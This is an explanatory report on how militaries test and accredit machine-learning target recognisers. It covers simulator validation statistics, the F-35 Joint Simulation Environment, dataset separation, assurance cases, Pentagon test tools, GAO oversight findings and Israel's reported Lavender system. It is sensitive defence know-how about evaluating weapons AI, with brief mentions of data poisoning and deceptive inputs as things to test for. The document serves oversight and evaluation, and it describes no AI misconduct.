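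The simulator's managers then plan the comparison. They have to name the quantities they will compare, the conditions they will vary and the live data they will collect, and justify the amount of data statistically. Measuring a live rate of about 90% to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, takes

n = 0.9 × 0.1 × (1.96 / 0.05)² = 138

independent encounters in each condition, however many the simulator can run.

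A poor simulator can pass if there is too little live data. Suppose it predicts that a recogniser will be right 95% of the time, but the true rate is 80%. The testers fly 20 encounters and reject the simulator only if a score that low would have less than a 5% chance of occurring at the predicted rate, which means 16 or fewer correct answers. At its true rate, the recogniser has a 41% chance of getting 17 or more right, in which case the simulator passes despite its 15-point error. "No significant difference" is therefore weak support unless the testers also show that they would probably have detected a difference that mattered.

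Under the manual, testers may not validate a simulation with data used to create, fit or train it. Live and simulated trials must have matching conditions and cover as much of the operating envelope as possible. Where no live data exist, testers can validate the simulator's parts separately, compare the simulator with a more detailed model, ask experts, or extrapolate from physical laws. They must report the lack of live data as a limitation, and it may prevent accreditation for that part of the envelope.

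DoD also requires estimates of statistical and systematic uncertainty. Statistical uncertainty comes from chance and shrinks with more runs. More runs do not reduce systematic uncertainty, which comes from a constant error, such as simulated rain that is always too thin. If 100,000 simulated encounters produce 200 false declarations, the simulated rate is 0.2%, give or take 0.03 percentage points. If the only live evidence is 299 encounters without a false declaration, the real rate could still be about 1%, five times the simulated rate, and more simulated runs would not rule that out.

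The simulator must be accredited before the runs that count towards the official result, although DOT&E can waive this for programmes it oversees. Under Instruction 5000.61, the Defense Intelligence Agency, rather than the test agency, has the final say on whether a simulation represents foreign forces accurately. For the munition, that could include what enemy vehicles look like.

### The F-35 Joint Simulation Environment

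The F-35 fighter's test programme shows how long accrediting a simulation can take. In the Joint Simulation Environment (JSE) in Maryland, pilots fly simulated missions in cockpits linked to a model that runs the aircraft's software. The test plan required 64 trials there against modern threats in numbers that open-air ranges could not reproduce. When the simulator missed its 2020 date, DOT&E said it was more than three years late. GAO reported that in August 2020 the programme office decided the simulator did not fully represent the F-35's capabilities and could not be used for further testing until engineers fixed it. GAO later attributed much of the more than ten-year delay in approving full-rate production to problems with the simulator.

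According to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, the programme's executive committee accredited the JSE "with limitations" on 1 September 2023. It still had 65 deficiencies against its requirements, in the aircraft model, the simulated battlespace and other models. DOT&E assessed the measures for working around them, judged that the testing would be adequate and let it proceed. Pilots completed all 64 trials that month:

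| Mission | Trials |
|---|---|
| Defence against enemy aircraft | 11 |
| Defence against cruise missiles | 22 |
| Combined attacks on aircraft, ground targets and air defences | 31 |

DOT&E noted that these were the last 42% of the mission trials that the initial operational test required. The JSE therefore supplied a large part of the evidence.

Public accounts differ on who made the accreditation decision. AFOTEC, the US Air Force's operational test centre, announced that it had finalised the accreditation, while DOT&E attributed the decision to the executive committee and mentioned a recommendation from the test agencies. The 2024 manual assigns the decision to the test agency.

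Whether the accreditation was justified depends partly on what the 65 deficiencies affected. An error in the model of a weapon that no trial used would be harmless, but an error in the model of the enemy's radar might not be. Outsiders can't check, because the public version of the February 2024 test report hides its overall conclusions, according to *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions*, an article by POGO, an advocacy group that obtained a redacted copy. The Pentagon approved full-rate production on 12 March 2024.

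A new version of the aircraft's software needs a new aircraft model, which needs its own accreditation. Engineers started integrating the next model in August 2024. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* lists its formal accreditation as planned for early fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. Accreditation at both the Maryland site and a new site in Nevada is planned for the last quarter of that fiscal year. It is unclear whether the earlier accreditation has happened.

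A shortage of live data may be the main limit on accrediting the JSE. A House Armed Services Committee document describes data from instrumented flights as essential to validating and accrediting the simulator, but DOT&E reports that too few test aircraft have the right instruments. In January 2026, *Navy F-35 pilots train to wield drones with touchscreen tablets* (Fletcher, 2026) reported that pilots had also used the JSE to practise with several AI-operated drones at once. The 2023 accreditation was for the F-35's initial operational test, so it would not by itself make the JSE acceptable for judging how those drones behave.

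Learned components can change much faster than this. Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-35, says that in a demonstration it flew a learned model that identifies the sources of radio and radar signals, retrained it within minutes on a new class and reloaded it for the next flight. If each retrained version needed an accreditation like that of the new aircraft model, the paperwork would take more than two years.

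### Why realistic pictures are not enough

A simulator for an image recogniser has to make the recogniser give the same outputs as the real scene would, whereas a flight simulator for pilots has to convince people.

In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed people and neural networks pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When the answer matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time, and ResNet-50, a widely used network trained on ordinary photographs, chose it about 22% of the time. An officer might approve a rendered truck because its outline, wheels and shadow look right, while the recogniser responds to paint that is too smooth. Conversely, crude graphics may be adequate if the recogniser ignores the crude details.

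Testers need to run the recogniser, with the weights that the munition will carry, on matching real and simulated scenes. Retraining can change which features the recogniser relies on, so a simulator that was adequate for one version may, without any change to the simulator itself, give misleading results for the next.

Simulated data can be useful for training without being a reliable test. In a 2017 experiment, *Driving in the Matrix*, Matthew Johnson-Roberson and colleagues trained car detectors on scenes from a video game. A detector trained on 10,000 game images did worse on real streets than one trained on about 3,000 photographs, but one trained on 50,000 game images did better. That result doesn't show that a detector's score on game images would match its score on real streets.

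### Measuring the gap

The simplest measure is the difference between the simulated and real success rates. It can hide a great deal. Suppose the munition's testers fly 200 encounters with military vehicles and rebuild each one in the simulator:

| | Right in flight | Wrong in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Right in simulator | 164 | 16 |
| Wrong in simulator | 16 | 4 |

Both rates are 90%, so the difference is zero, with a 95% interval of about 5.5 points either way. But the simulator reproduced only 4 of the 20 flight failures, and two would be expected by chance. A scenario search in this simulator would therefore miss most flight failures, and most of the failures it found would not occur in flight.

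The pairs also show whether the simulator helps in estimating the real rate. Testers can run thousands of simulated encounters and correct the result by the average difference between flight and simulator in the pairs. If σ² is the variance of a single result and ρ the correlation between the two results in a pair, the variance of that correction is

2σ²(1 − ρ) / n,

compared with σ² / n for the flights alone. The simulator therefore helps only if ρ is above 0.5. Here it is about 0.11, and the corrected estimate has a standard error of 2.8 points, against 2.1 for the 200 flights by themselves. The testers would do better to ignore the simulator. With a correlation of 0.9 the standard error would fall to 0.95 points, as good as flying about 1,000 encounters.

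Other measures compare what happens inside the network. For a neuron whose output has mean μ and standard deviation σ, one such measure, the Fréchet distance, is

(μ_real − μ_sim)² + (σ_real − σ_sim)²,

if the outputs follow a normal distribution. A mean of 0.6 and a deviation of 0.2 on real images, against 0.9 and 0.1 on simulated ones, give 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10. This needs no matching pairs or labels, so it is a quick way to find a bad simulator. But nobody can tell from 0.10 alone how many trucks the recogniser would get wrong, and two sets of images can have a distance of zero while the recogniser fails on different scenes in each.

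Experiments that repeat simulated tests with real vehicles are more direct. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Daniel Fremont and colleagues simulated an automated car meeting a pedestrian, then ran selected cases on a test track. Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and 93.3% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track. The team made few track runs and chose the cases deliberately, so these aren't accuracy rates for simulators in general. The track runs resemble the Keyport sea trials, in which two of five pairs behaved as the simulator had predicted.

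### The four datasets

Accreditation under Instruction 5000.61 covers data as well as simulators. DoD Manual 5000.101 distinguishes four datasets. The table gives the purpose of each and the checks that follow from that purpose.

| Dataset | Purpose | Who uses it | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Setting the weights | Developers | Origin, labels, tampering and missing conditions |
| Validation | Tuning settings such as the size of each weight adjustment | Developers | Same population as the training data, but separate flights |
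| Test | Measuring the finished model | Developers and testers | No tuning on it; both sides obtain the same score |
| Independent test | Judging performance in operational use | Testers only | No item in common with the others; realistic, with unfamiliar and faulty inputs |

The second set's name is confusing because developers use the set to tune the model. A good score on it therefore does not show that the model is adequate for its intended use, which is what validation means here. Testers are not allowed to use the training set to evaluate operational performance, but the manual gives them access to it because they need to know what images the developers had to confirm that their own are new.

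A developer can follow the rule against shared items and still test a model mostly on near-copies of its training data. Suppose the developer has video from 100 flights and assigns each frame at random, 80% to training and 20% to testing. No frame is in both sets, but 96% of test frames have an adjacent, nearly identical frame in the training set, because the chance that both neighbours also went to testing is only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Checkers should confirm that no flight has frames in both sets, as well as search for near-identical pictures.

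The manual allows synthetic images in both the training set and the independent test set, which can cause a subtler overlap. If the same program generated the images in both sets, they will share its errors even if they have no images in common. A recogniser that has learned to rely on how the program draws tank tracks will score well on both sets but may perform badly in flight. Using a different image generator for the independent set would reduce this risk, and using real images would reduce it further.

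Each programme appoints a trusted agent, who helps the test organisations build and maintain the independent set and withhold it from developers. The manual suggests judging the set's adequacy by how much it differs from the training data and by whether it contains the combinations of features found where the component will be used. The second criterion is close to the combinatorial comparison that Lanus and colleagues applied to satellite images. The set should also grow over time, so to find out whether a retrained recogniser has improved, testers need to run the old version on the enlarged set as well.

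Jordan and Sparrow (2025), in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, count cleaning and transforming data as verification, sampling and dividing it as validation, and testing on a portion chosen for a particular application as accreditation. Applying these traditional terms to data gives data engineers and weapons testers a common vocabulary, but it leaves out the official who must use the test score as evidence and answer for the accreditation decision.

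### Joining the evidence in an assurance case

The people who approve a weapon receive failure counts, coverage tables, proofs and accredited simulations, which have no common unit. An assurance case combines this evidence into a structured argument that the system is acceptable for a stated use. Engineers often draw it as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it and evidence at the ends of the branches. A diamond marks a claim that still lacks support.

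For the invented munition, the main claim might be that version 7 of the recogniser is acceptable in one named region, in daylight and dusk, dry weather and rain, until the weights or the region change. A short case could look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Condition or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| It declares at most 1% of civilian trucks military | 299 live encounters without a false declaration | 95% confidence; each encounter from a separate flight; none in rain at dusk |
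| It finds enough military vehicles | A designed experiment in every condition the range permits | None in rain at dusk |
| The tests covered the important pairs of conditions | Coverage table: 11 of 12 pairs | Rain with dusk missing |
| The munition stays in its permitted area | Proof about the monitor | Gusts push it at most 3 metres per second; flights measured them |
| The fielded recogniser is the tested one | Identical weight files; reference images rerun on the weapon's chip | A finite set of images |
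| It also works in rain at dusk | Simulated encounters only | Gap: no live data, so no accreditation for this use |

The last row undermines the main claim. If rain at dusk makes up 2% of encounters and the recogniser could fail in all of them, the failure rate over the whole mix could be as high as

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 100% = 2.98%,

nearly three times the limit. The developers can find a range that allows such flights, or they can narrow the main claim to exclude rain at dusk. The narrower claim needs a new sub-claim, that the munition will not attack in those conditions. That one is easier to support, because a monitor can measure rain and light without having to recognise a truck.

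Jordan and Sparrow list three parts of a model's trustworthiness: it dependably does what its designers intended, it dependably does nothing undesirable, and the people who work with it dependably use it correctly. The case above does not address the third part, so a real case would need trials with operators.

### AMLAS, JSP 936 and the American assurance package

The best-known method for building such a case around a learned component is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021. It has six stages, and each produces both evidence and a piece of the argument:

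1. Scoping: define the component's role and the safety requirements it inherits from the whole system.
2. Requirements: turn these into measurable requirements for performance and robustness.
3. Data: justify that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. Learning: record and justify the choice of model and the way developers trained it.
5. Verification: check the model against its requirements with data that the developers did not use.
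6. Deployment: check that it still meets them inside the real system.

At the second stage, "don't attack civilian trucks" might become "at most 1% of encounters, at heights from 200 to 1,000 metres". At the third, the team would identify the data for rain at dusk as incomplete before training the recogniser. If a later stage fails, the team returns to an earlier one. AMLAS separates development data, internal test data and verification data, much as Manual 5000.101 separates its four sets.

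AMLAS provides a pattern for the argument but does not specify how much evidence is enough. York's main worked example is a car that detects pedestrians, with no enemy trying to deceive it. AMLAS also takes the whole system's safety requirements as given, so if they omit ambulances, for instance, a safety case can meet every requirement and still not cover ambulances. In 2022 the York group published a companion method, SACE, for the whole autonomous system and its surroundings.

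Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. A joint service publication (JSP) contains rules for the whole department. JSP 936 directs teams on how to apply the ministry's ethical principles for AI, which include reliability, throughout a system's life, and makes named senior officers responsible for doing so. British defence projects were already familiar with safety cases, which are assurance cases limited to safety. JSP 936 mainly covers duties and oversight, and does not appear to set a failure rate or a number of trials for a recogniser.

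The Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems describes a related idea, the "assurance package", and includes supporting accreditation and certification in the testers' work. A weapon may need several approvals, and Jordan and Sparrow show how one weakness affects many of them. Poor training data leads safety reviewers to ask about coverage, cybersecurity reviewers to ask about data poisoning, and those who apply Directive 3000.09 to ask about unintended engagements. Jordan and Sparrow also ask whether testers can describe a model's worst-case performance, and its sensitivity to small changes in input, well enough to support accreditation at all. Testers may be unable to do so for a large recogniser, because tests and proofs can cover so little of its input space.

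### Confirmation bias and the problem of scoring

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. A team that sets out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may overlook or explain away contrary evidence. She recommended that analysts instead look for ways the system could be unsafe.

A British military accident supports her concern. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the safety case had been the best opportunity to catch the design flaws behind the accident, and that the people who prepared it had missed that opportunity. A widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway had turned the work into a paperwork exercise, and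 many of the hazards it listed were still open. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, easier to understand and written by people who knew the aircraft. He also proposed renaming them "risk cases" to discourage the assumption of safety.

Defenders of assurance cases add that every approval rests on some argument, and that a written argument is easier to challenge. A reviewer reading the munition's assurance case can see at once that nothing supports the claim about rain at dusk, a gap that could go unnoticed in separate test reports. This defence depends on reviewers who want to find gaps and don't answer to the programme manager.

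The second criticism is of reducing the whole case to one number, which an official might want. If the munition's six sub-claims were independent and each had a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be 0.95⁶, or 74%. These conditions aren't met, because the 95% from the acceptance test isn't the chance that its sub-claim is true, the proof has no percentage, and the same lack of live data for rain at dusk affects four of the six rows. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed published methods for calculating confidence in assurance arguments. They found that the methods could give implausible results, and that their proponents had usually offered an illustrative example instead of a controlled experiment or a study of past systems. They concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone relied on them to approve a critical system.

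Some researchers have responded by replacing the score with a search for doubts. In eliminative argumentation, which John Goodenough and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University, reviewers list reasons why each claim might be false and try to rule them out. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 similarly requires authors to record and answer possible objections, called defeaters. For the munition, the list might include mislabelled trucks, frames from the same flight, a compressed network on the chip and enemy vehicles painted like ambulances. This directly counters confirmation bias, because people get credit for finding faults. It doesn't produce a reliable score either, because a team that has ruled out nine of ten doubts may not have ruled out the most important one, and the list includes only doubts that somebody thought of.

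## Which methods armed forces use on real systems

An assurance case for a real weapon needs test results from that weapon. Armed forces have published rules for testing learned components, and the Pentagon has paid for software to help test them, but public test results for a learned component in a fielded weapon are hard to find. Most of the public documents are American.

### What the Pentagon's test manual covers

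In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies examined how well the Air Force could test AI-enabled systems. It found that the Air Force was in the early stages of adopting modern AI and recommended putting one senior official in charge of testing such systems.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) took effect in December 2024 and covers operational and live-fire tests across the department. It applies to ordinary acquisitions, missile defence and secret programmes under special access controls. It treats supervised learning as the most mature area for such tests and, for now, leaves out reinforcement learning and generative AI. It is unclear whether the Department has revised the manual since.

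Because of the exclusion, the manual may cover only some of a weapon's machine-learning components. It covers the invented munition's recogniser, which learned from labelled images, but would not cover a guidance network on the same aircraft that learned by reinforcement in a simulator. The network's developers would still have to meet the general testing requirements of Directive 3000.09, but would have no detailed procedures for doing so.

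The manual names differential, combinatorial and fuzz testing only as examples of the latest methods, so a programme could comply without using any of them. The procedures do not require neuron coverage or a mathematical proof. The glossary overstates the reach of combinatorial testing, describing it as a technique that aims to test "all possible interactions" of the inputs. The 12 tests given earlier for six factors with three levels each cover every pair of values, but they include fewer than 2% of the 729 full combinations.

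Other, more demanding parts of the manual require planners to state how often developers retrain a model and whether it also trains during the test. Suppose a recogniser updates itself after every flight, and its error rate falls from 3% to 0.5% over the test. The failure count then combines results from different versions of the recogniser, but the army will field only the last one. An update could also make the recogniser worse, and this might not be visible in a good average.

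Testers are meant to negotiate contract terms that give them the trained weights, the training settings and the developers' datasets. Live-fire tests must include attacks on the learned component, such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to deceive it. After fielding, the test organisations must support monitoring, for example with automatic alerts and a way to restore an earlier version. Several of the methods described so far fit these duties, but the manual leaves the choice to each programme.

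### The Pentagon's shared test tools

Until recently, American programmes mostly had to build their own software for testing learned components. *CDAO JATIC*, a page by the contractor Kitware, describes these tools as fragmented, with few guarantees that one programme's would work with another's. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) set up the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) to supply shared tools. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) lists the problems JATIC was meant to address: testers with little knowledge of AI, tools that were hard to use across different missions, and a lack of tools for realistic conditions. JATIC's tools test only the model, and the first ones were for image classification and object detection.

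Two of its tools, the Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) and the Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK), are for image recognisers. The software company OpenTeams describes them alongside DataEval, the library for examining datasets. DataEval checks for duplicates, outliers, misleading correlations, and differences between training data and field data. It also estimates a dataset's irreducible error, the share of images that even the best possible recogniser would get wrong.

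Some error is irreducible because a distant truck and a distant armoured car can produce the same few grey pixels. One standard way to estimate it is to give each image the label of the most similar other image and count the mistakes. With two classes and a large dataset, if this simple rule has an error rate R, the irreducible error lies between

(1 − √(1 − 2R)) / 2 and R.

If the rule mislabels 18% of vehicle images taken from 1,000 metres, the irreducible error is between 10% and 18%, so retraining on such images cannot bring the overall error below 10%. The recogniser could still meet its 1% limit on civilian trucks by calling every doubtful vehicle civilian, but it would then miss many military ones. The army would do better to buy a sharper camera or fly lower. However, the estimate depends on how the software measures similarity, and wrong labels will inflate it.

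To compare training images with images from the field, analysts can use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. They take one measurement, such as brightness, and find the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. At the 5% level, the gap counts as a real difference if it exceeds about

1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m),

where n and m are the numbers of images. Suppose 10% of the training images fall below some brightness, and 30% of the images from a new region do. With 1,000 training images and 100 new ones, the threshold is 14 points, so a gap of 20 points raises an alarm. With only 30 new images, the threshold is 25 points, and the same gap passes unnoticed. An alarm shows that the images have changed, but the recogniser may cope perfectly well with darker pictures.

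XAITK helps show which parts of a picture affect a recogniser's answer. A simple method is to cover one part at a time and see how the score changes. If covering a truck lowers its "military" score from 0.9 to 0.8, but covering the snow around it lowers the score to 0.3, the recogniser is relying mostly on the snow. DataEval might have revealed this problem earlier by detecting that military vehicles and snow appeared together in the training data.

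NRTK generates realistic alterations to images. The munition's testers could add increasing amounts of haze to 1,000 labelled frames to find the level at which the recogniser's performance becomes unacceptable. As in metamorphic testing, they don't have to relabel the frames as long as the vehicles remain visible. However, real haze may differ from artificial haze.

These tools can find a weakness early, when it is cheap to fix, but they do not test a whole weapon. In the Department of Defense manual, operational tests evaluate the model as part of the complete system, including any effect of compressing it to fit the weapon's computer.

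### How mature each method is

A US Army research centre recently tried its target-recognition software with an operational unit and used soldiers' comments to adapt it for drones, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones*. The Army trained the software on images of targets in a range of environments, including hidden and camouflaged targets. This public account gives no error rate, number of encounters or pass mark. The Army plans a live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. Yuma is in a desert, so flights there will probably provide little evidence of how the software performs in rain at dusk.

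The table compares the methods. "Yes" means a public source supports the entry for a learned component. "Partly" means the source covers only a related method, a prototype or part of the task. "Conventional" means the source concerns equipment without a learned component. "Unclear" means the sources discussed so far do not show whether armed forces use the method, which is not evidence that they avoid it.

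| Method | Named in official guidance | Available as a maintained tool | Used in a named programme | Evidence published for a fielded weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed experiments | Yes: Pentagon autonomy guidebook | Unclear | Conventional: surface radar, re-examined after its test | Unclear |
| Combinatorial testing | Yes: Department of Defense manual | Partly: DataEval measures coverage by similarity | Unclear | Unclear |
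| Neuron coverage | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Fuzz and differential testing | Yes: Department of Defense manual | Partly: NRTK alters images | Unclear | Unclear |
| Scenario search | Yes: Pentagon autonomy guidebook | Unclear | Conventional: ACAS X, for civil aircraft | Unclear |
| Statistical acceptance tests | Conventional: US and British handbooks | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
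| Bayesian reliability estimates | Conventional: DOT&E reliability guidance | Unclear | Conventional: Stryker vehicles, from past data | Conventional: Stryker vehicles |
| Mathematical proof | Yes: Pentagon AI guidebook | Yes: α,β-CROWN | Partly: early ACAS Xu prototype | Unclear |
| Runtime assurance | Yes: both Pentagon guidebooks | Unclear | Conventional: Auto GCAS on the F-16 | Conventional: Auto GCAS recovery in 2016 |
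| Accredited simulation | Yes: Department of Defense manual | Partly: Joint Simulation Environment, for the F-35 | Conventional: F-35 | Conventional: F-35, with conclusions withheld |
| Independent test set | Yes: Department of Defense manual | Partly: DataEval finds duplicates | Unclear | Unclear |
| Assurance case | Yes: Pentagon AI guidebook | Unclear | Conventional: RAF Nimrod | Conventional: review that found the case inadequate |

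No method has a "yes" in either of the last two columns. Programmes with learned components exist, including the X-62A flights and the Army's target-recognition trial, but the public accounts of them describe what the systems did, not which verification methods the testers used or what the testers found.

Official approval also does not correspond closely to a method's technical maturity. Formal proof has the best tools, with an annual competition to compare them, but nobody can write the specification that an image recogniser would need. Acceptance tests use simple mathematics and have decades of handbooks behind them. An army could apply one to a recogniser now if it had enough independent encounters and reliable labels, so the obstacle is the cost of data.

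The entries for Auto GCAS and the F-35 are useful procedural precedents. Auto GCAS is evidence that an air force will trust a monitor to take control of an aircraft, but not of how well such a monitor would work with a neural network in charge, because a network may get into situations that a human pilot would avoid.

### Verification and monitoring in ten American projects

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, gives the best recent view inside American programmes. The Pentagon had reported 378 AI use cases by February of that year. GAO surveyed ten projects, each from a different part of the department, and measured them against a 2021 memo. The memo's six "tenets" include verification and real-time monitoring.

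*Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские беспилотники*, an article on the GAO report in the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty, names several of the projects. The Army wants its planned XM30 infantry fighting vehicle to have sensors that find and track enemy drones. The Navy is adding automatic target recognition to uncrewed vessels, and Special Operations Command is developing CHAOS, which would let air and sea drones from different manufacturers work together. Cyber Command's project uses AI agents and a large language model. The 2024 test manual probably covers target recognisers like the Navy's, but it would not cover the language model because it excludes generative AI.

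Six projects had identified risks, three had uncertain monitoring, and four had requirements that, according to KJZZ, were not aligned with the tenets. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that none of the requirements in those four cases matched the tenets, whereas KJZZ's wording allows that some did. Either way, the problem affects verification, because testers can't judge whether a measured error rate of 2% is a pass if nobody has written down an acceptable rate.

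The number of projects with identified risks, six, is harder to interpret. Testing is partly meant to find risks, so the figure could reflect good practice as much as poor design. A team that reports no risks may have a safe system, or it may not have looked for any.

Uncertainty about monitoring is more worrying, because the Department of Defense manual requires a monitoring plan in a programme's test strategy, well before fielding. But the three uncertain answers are not enough to estimate how common the problem is across the department. GAO selected the projects, and even in a random sample of ten, three uncertain answers would be consistent with a true share from about 7% to 65%.

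Officials may also have interpreted the tenets in different ways. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* lists inconsistent interpretation of the guidance among the problems that a functioning council was supposed to resolve. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The division that runs it had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete that April. The Pentagon agreed to address the staffing shortage and give the council a charter, but had done neither by 22 October, according to KJZZ.

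The Pentagon wants to move faster. GAO describes a January 2026 strategy that sets new timelines for AI development and calls for metrics that assess how new capabilities affect the mission. These metrics could help testers if they include harmful mistakes as well as successful missions. Otherwise, a munition that destroys more vehicles per day would look better even if it also hit more civilian trucks.

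### Fewer people to judge the evidence

DOT&E, the operational test office, reviews the evidence for major weapons and approves exceptions to the test manual for the programmes it oversees. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the Defense Secretary cut nearly 100 of DOT&E's civilian posts in 2025. According to an earlier GAO report, from June 2026, some of the remaining action officers now handle more programmes or work outside their expertise. GAO warned that troops could receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls.

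Learned components make this loss more serious. In its report for fiscal year 2024, DOT&E warned that the complexity of software and AI models "cannot be adequately tested in dedicated operational tests alone". It wanted to use data from a weapon's entire development. To do that, somebody has to follow a programme for years and notice, for instance, that the 299 clean encounters came from 13 flights, or that the developers retrained the recogniser after the tenth flight.

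DOT&E's stated plans conflict with the cuts. Its *2025 Annual Report* lists AI and autonomy among the technologies that test ranges, procedures and staff must keep up with, and calls for investment in recruiting and training people with AI skills. Shared tools such as JATIC can save a small staff some time, but an officer still has to decide whether a good score measures what matters.

### Evidence from other countries

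Britain has published a fair amount about oversight, including JSP 936 and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025). The report describes an ethics panel, set up in 2021, that advises on and scrutinises the ministry's AI policies. Neither document gives the failure rate of any particular recogniser, nor does the British reliability manual discussed earlier.

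NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024 and called for an alliance-wide network for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. This could spare smaller members the cost of building their own facilities. They would still need to agree on which conditions the results cover, since a recogniser that passed on Spanish roads in summer would need more evidence before being used in Norway in winter. Individual members buy most of the weapons, so they are more likely than NATO to hold any test results.

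French researchers develop PyRAT, the verifier that can account for rounding, but it is unclear whether the French armed forces use it on weapons. It is also unclear what tests South Korea and China require for learned components in their weapons.

The closest thing to a published acceptance figure comes from a press report about Israeli intelligence software. In April 2024 +972 Magazine reported, citing Israeli intelligence officers, that the army had used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said the army approved its wide use after staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its selections and found about 90% correct. The army denied using an AI system to identify militants and said its software helps analysts cross-check information.

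If the account is right, the sample of 300 cases was large enough for a fairly precise estimate, with a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points either way for a result of 90%. The labels are a bigger weakness, because the checkers had to judge each person's affiliation from intelligence that may have been wrong.

The 90% also measures something different from the munition's 1% limit. It is the share of marked people who were marked correctly, while the limit applies to the share of civilian trucks that the munition wrongly declares military. Suppose a system screens a million people, of whom 30,000 are militants, and marks 30,000 people, 90% of them correctly. It has wrongly marked 3,000 of the 970,000 people who are not militants, or about 0.3%, which is well within a 1% limit on false declarations.
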